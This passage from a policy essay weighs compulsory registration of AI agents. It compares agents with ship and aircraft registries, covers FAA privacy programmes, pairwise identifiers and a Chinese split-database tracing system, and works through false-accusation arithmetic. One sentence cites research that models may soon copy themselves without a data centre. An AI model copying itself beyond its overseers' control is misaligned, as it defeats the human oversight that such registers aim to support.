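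How much identification a service needs also depends on what the identification is for. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) lists several reasons to identify agents, including settling liability, serving agents more efficiently and keeping out malicious requests. Some businesses also have a commercial reason, because an agent that compares prices never sees their advertisements. These purposes call for different information, and some may not require an identity. A shop selling a £20 e-book needs to know that the payment is good, and perhaps that the agent is authorised to spend £20, but not who sent the agent.

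The second premise is therefore strongest for agents that can seriously harm strangers and have no existing account linking them to a principal. It is weaker for a shopping assistant that uses its owner's login and bank card.

### What ships have that agents lack

The third premise faces the most obvious objection, which is that software is not much like a ship.

| What helps registration work | Ship or airliner | AI agent |
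|---|---|---|
| High cost of replacement | Months, and usually millions of dollars | Often seconds, and almost nothing |
| Only one of it | One hull or airframe, in one place | Identical copies can run at once, then split or merge |
| Long life | Usually decades | Anything from milliseconds to years |
| Access for officials | In port, at an airport or by boarding | Through a deployer, unless it runs on its user's own machine |
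| Dependence on other businesses | Ports, insurers, fuel suppliers | Computing power, accounts, payments |

Britain stopped the Smyrtos by holding it in Weymouth Bay. Holding a computer may not stop an agent, because even one conversation with a language model can move between chips around the world, as Arbel and colleagues point out. Confiscation would be an even weaker threat than it is to drone owners. Hadfield and colleagues want identifiers that work for agents lasting 20 milliseconds or 20 years and that record which other agents each one came from. No inspector could examine a 20-millisecond agent while it was running.

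Agents are easier to check than ships in one respect, because a website can automatically check a signature on every request. The website can then easily refuse an agent that has no identifier, even if nobody can find the computer the agent runs on.

### Where services can require an identifier

The usual reply to the objection is that agents, whatever they are trying to do, still depend on other people for money, energy and above all computing power. Arbel and colleagues call this the resource constraint thesis. Governments could therefore regulate the businesses that supply these resources instead of looking for each agent.

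Hadfield and colleagues suggest that agents should have to show identification to open bank accounts, rent AI chips or synthesise biological materials. Chan and colleagues add services that agents use to contact people, such as telephone networks, messaging services and platforms that hire humans for small tasks.

Payments are the most promising of these points because banks already have to identify their customers and can freeze accounts. But Hadfield and colleagues warn that strict limits could push agents towards cryptocurrencies, which have no built-in identity checks and no way to reverse a payment. They doubt that governments could extend customer checks across the whole economy. They suggest that developers train agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a human explicitly tells them to use it. This would work only for agents whose developers agreed to train them this way.

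Checks on computing power have a larger gap, because a cloud company can ask who is renting its chips, but someone who runs an agent at home doesn't rent any. Blycha and colleagues cite research suggesting that models may soon be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. Checking the identity of chip renters would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents belonged to an AI company.

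Accounts are an intermediate case. A service can require an identifier before it opens an account for an agent. An assistant like Comet uses its owner's account instead, but that account can at least be traced to a principal.

The reply therefore works only for agents that need something from a business willing to check their registration. Sanctions on tankers have the same limit. The reply also supports a weaker conclusion than the original one, because if banks do the checking, an agent that never deals with a bank has no obvious need to be on the register.

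### What an identifier can reveal

Whether compulsory registration does more good than harm depends heavily on who can read the register and what other records they can combine with it. Flanagan compares knowing that someone visited several airline websites with knowing that they told an agent to find a flight that suits their medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Nobody involved in the booking needs all of that information, but if the agent used one identifier everywhere, the airline, the recruiter and the pharmacy could combine their records.

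An identifier can cause this problem even if it doesn't contain a name. Chan and colleagues note that the times and details of an agent's activities can reveal its user, and that companies could follow an identifier between services as they follow people with cookies. Businesses might then try to influence the agent's purchases, and political campaigns might try to influence its user's vote. Services could also rank users by characteristics that happen to correlate with fraud, and unfairly turn some away. Chan and colleagues expect pressure to attach more information to identifiers once they exist.

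### How US aircraft owners limit tracking

American aviation has a precedent for disclosing identities to some parties but not others. The FAA now gives aircraft owners three ways to make it harder for strangers to connect them with their flights.

The first, described in the FAA's *Limiting Aircraft Data Displayed (LADD)*, applies to the agency's own data feed. An owner can have the aircraft's flights removed from the feed, or let tracking companies receive the data but not display it publicly. Companies that take the feed must agree to these terms. The aircraft's broadcast doesn't change, so a website that gathers signals with its own receivers and doesn't take part in the programme can still show the flight.

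Owners can also replace the aircraft's 24-bit address with a temporary one that the public register doesn't link to them. The FAA issues these addresses under the programme described in its *ADS-B Privacy*, and the aircraft flies under a call sign from an approved commercial provider. The FAA can still identify the aircraft for the military, homeland security officials or local police. An owner may request another address after 20 days. The temporary address is valid only in US-managed airspace, so it can't be used for a flight from New York to London. AOPA's *FAA streamlines ADS-B privacy program* dates the programme to 2019, and PolicyRisk's *FAA Seeks Comments on Renewing Plane Privacy Address Paperwork* (2026) reports that the agency was seeking to renew its application process in August 2026.

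The third option is to ask the FAA to withhold the owner's name and address from public view. Congress gave the agency until 16 May 2026 to set up a procedure for this (Federal Register, 2025), and it began taking requests in March 2025 (FAA, 2025). Airlines and government bodies are not eligible. In late August 2026, the FAA's instructions, *Request to Withhold Aircraft Ownership Data*, still described the process as one the agency was establishing.

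On 31 July 2026, four aviation groups urged the FAA to interpret its power to disclose owners' details narrowly. In their letter, AOPA's *Implementation of Section 803 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024* (2026), they point out that the law compels aircraft owners to supply these details, and they object to other people using them for unrelated purposes. The same objection would apply to a compulsory register of agents, perhaps more strongly, because an agent's activities can reveal much more about its owner than an aircraft's flights do.

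Airports want to keep their access to the aircraft register. AAAE (2025), which represents airport executives, says they use it to reach owners in an emergency, enforce noise rules and send bills, and asks for a secure database that airport staff could still search. Police may also have trouble identifying owners. FLYING Magazine's *Thoughts on FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 and Data Privacy* describes an agency that came across a temporary address and didn't know about the programme behind it, and says police have no good tool for finding the owner. This is one critic's account, but it resembles the early trouble police had with Remote ID.

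Participants quoted by NBAA (2026) say the feed and address programmes work for operators who "take their tracking seriously". A security specialist quoted in the association's earlier article warns that one photograph of someone leaving the aircraft can defeat the protection in the register.

### A different identifier for each service

Everyone who receives a broadcast sees the same temporary address. An agent usually sends each request to one service, so it can show each service a different identifier, called a pairwise pseudonymous identifier. NIST's *Pairwise Pseudonymous Identifier* defines this as an identifier that an identity provider generates for use at a specific relying party.

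Suppose a woman's agent deals with a pharmacy, a recruiter and a bank. A registrar checks who she is and issues the agent three identifiers:

| Relying party | Identifier it sees |
|---|---|
| Pharmacy | P-381 |
| Recruiter | R-927 |
| Bank | B-154 |

The pharmacy sees the same identifier, P-381, every time, so it can recognise the agent or block it. The recruiter sees a different identifier for the same agent, so if the two compare their lists, they find no match. If the agent defrauds the pharmacy, a court can order the registrar to disclose who is behind P-381.

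Hadfield and colleagues describe a design of this kind from a workshop they held in August 2026, and compare the identifier to a licence plate. A service could ignore the identifier, check only that it exists, or ask for parts of a profile listing the agent's models, authority and perhaps its principal. A neutral third party could hold the sensitive parts and release them only through due process after the agent had caused harm.

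Separate identifiers don't hide everything, since the pharmacy and the recruiter might both have the woman's email address. He et al. add that when an agent books appointments for one household, the bookings themselves reveal which household it is. NIST also allows a group of services to share one identifier, and expects whoever sets up the group to consider whether users understand which services belong to it.

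Giving an agent a different identifier on each website protects privacy, but it also makes a bad agent harder to deal with. If several websites complain about it, only the registrar can tell that the complaints are about the same agent.

### Who must be trusted

Pairwise identifiers prevent the pharmacy and the recruiter from linking their records of the woman's agent, but the registrar can still link all the agent's dealings. She has to trust the registrar not to misuse that power, and to keep thieves and curious employees out of its records.

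A Chinese national system described by He and colleagues divides the information needed to trace an agent between two government bodies. The Ministry of Public Security verifies a person's identity and gives the State Information Center a reference number without the person's name. The center records which agents belong to that number. To trace an agent, a legal authority first makes the center hand over the number and then makes the ministry identify the person. Someone who broke into only one of the databases could not link an agent to a named person.

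This system hides the pairwise number from shops and other services and shows them one public address for the agent wherever it goes. They can therefore combine their records of the agent, though they don't learn its principal's name. The workshop's design protects users better against this combining of records.

The larger weakness is that both bodies belong to the same state. He and colleagues, who include people responsible for building and running the system, openly acknowledge that no technical control stops an improper order that both bodies obey. The person traced isn't told, and no overseer can currently combine the two sets of logs to review a complete trace. Government agencies can also ask for a block on a principal's agents, and the rules for appeals are unsettled. He and colleagues conclude that such a system is defensible only where something credibly constrains the tracing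 authority, but decline to judge whether China meets that condition.

A mathematical safeguard would be to split a secret among several trustees, so that tracing required, say, any three out of five. He and his colleagues accept that this would resist abuse better, but they expect the state to appoint the trustees in practice. Legitimate investigations would also stall if too few trustees were available.

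The information a register collects matters, as does who runs it. A registrar needs little information to link an agent to a name, but to certify each agent as safe, it might have to inspect the agent's instructions and memory, which could include details of the owner's illnesses, travel plans and relationships. Few ship registers hold such personal information. In a country with weak courts, compulsory registration of personal agents could become a surveillance system, even if its designers meant only to help fraud victims.

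### False accusation and exclusion

A register can also lead investigators to the wrong person. Suppose that in one year 1,000 agents cause harm under their own identifiers, and thieves cause harm under another 200 that they have stolen. The share of traces that end at an innocent person is

200 / (1,000 + 200) ≈ 17 per cent

This would be true even if the register contained a hundred million agents and theft was extremely rare. Now suppose registration works as a deterrent, and only 300 agents cause harm under their own identifiers while the thefts continue. The share rises to

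200 / (300 + 200) = 40 per cent

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a trace should start an investigation rather than settle it. A match proves less as a register gets better at deterring people from misusing their own identifiers.

A trace can also lead to someone who took part but wasn't in charge. He and colleagues expect a black market in which people lend their verified identities for money or under threat, as has happened under other real-name systems. In the Chinese design, a person proves their identity once and can then link any number of agents to it, so one lent identity could cover a whole fleet.

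Exclusion harms people who have done nothing wrong, especially those who run their own agents and have no deployer to issue an identifier. Chan and colleagues fear that identified agents may come to deal mainly with one another, so that people would have to register or lose access to much of the digital economy. Similarly, He and colleagues observe that the pressure to join a voluntary scheme grows as more services require it. Registration could thus become compulsory in practice without any parliament voting for it.

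### Weaker conclusions

Several more limited policies avoid some of these costs.

| Policy | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary identifiers | People who object can stay out | A missing identifier proves little |
| Identifiers for high-stakes services | Leaves most everyday activity alone | Misses harm that doesn't involve those services |
| Registration of principals | Avoids counting agents | Doesn't show which agent acted |

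The best precedent for voluntary identifiers is HTTPS, the secure form of web connection. Chan and colleagues note that it became normal without central enforcement, largely because browsers, search engines and other organisations pushed for it. Hadfield and colleagues think their design could also start without new law, using existing standards. But websites adopted HTTPS partly because they wanted visitors to trust them, and a principal who wants to hide has no such motive. Arbel and colleagues expect that voluntary adoption will not be enough.

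Chan and colleagues favour concentrating requirements on high-stakes services, with limited access for unidentified agents, but recommend only "limited experimentation" for now. Hadfield and colleagues compare agents with people, who need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. Requiring identification only for high-stakes services fits the evidence for the third premise better than universal registration does, because the requirement applies where somebody can check it. People who run an agent at home to summarise the news would not have to register it. Governments would still have to decide which services count as high-stakes, and revise the list as agents learned to do more.

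Registering principals instead of agents would avoid the problem of deciding how many agents a swarm contains. Estonia's proposed code partly does this by linking an agent to a person, and an A-corp would link it to a company instead. A narrower version would cover only businesses and public bodies, exempting private individuals' agents unless a court ordered disclosure. That would protect the people with most to fear from surveillance, but also exempt fraudsters who work alone.

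A bank could combine the last two policies by accepting payments only from agents whose identifiers lead to a principal it has verified. It would not need to know how many other agents that principal runs. If the principal were a company, though, the bank would need to know who controls it, and the Treasury has just stopped collecting that information from American companies.
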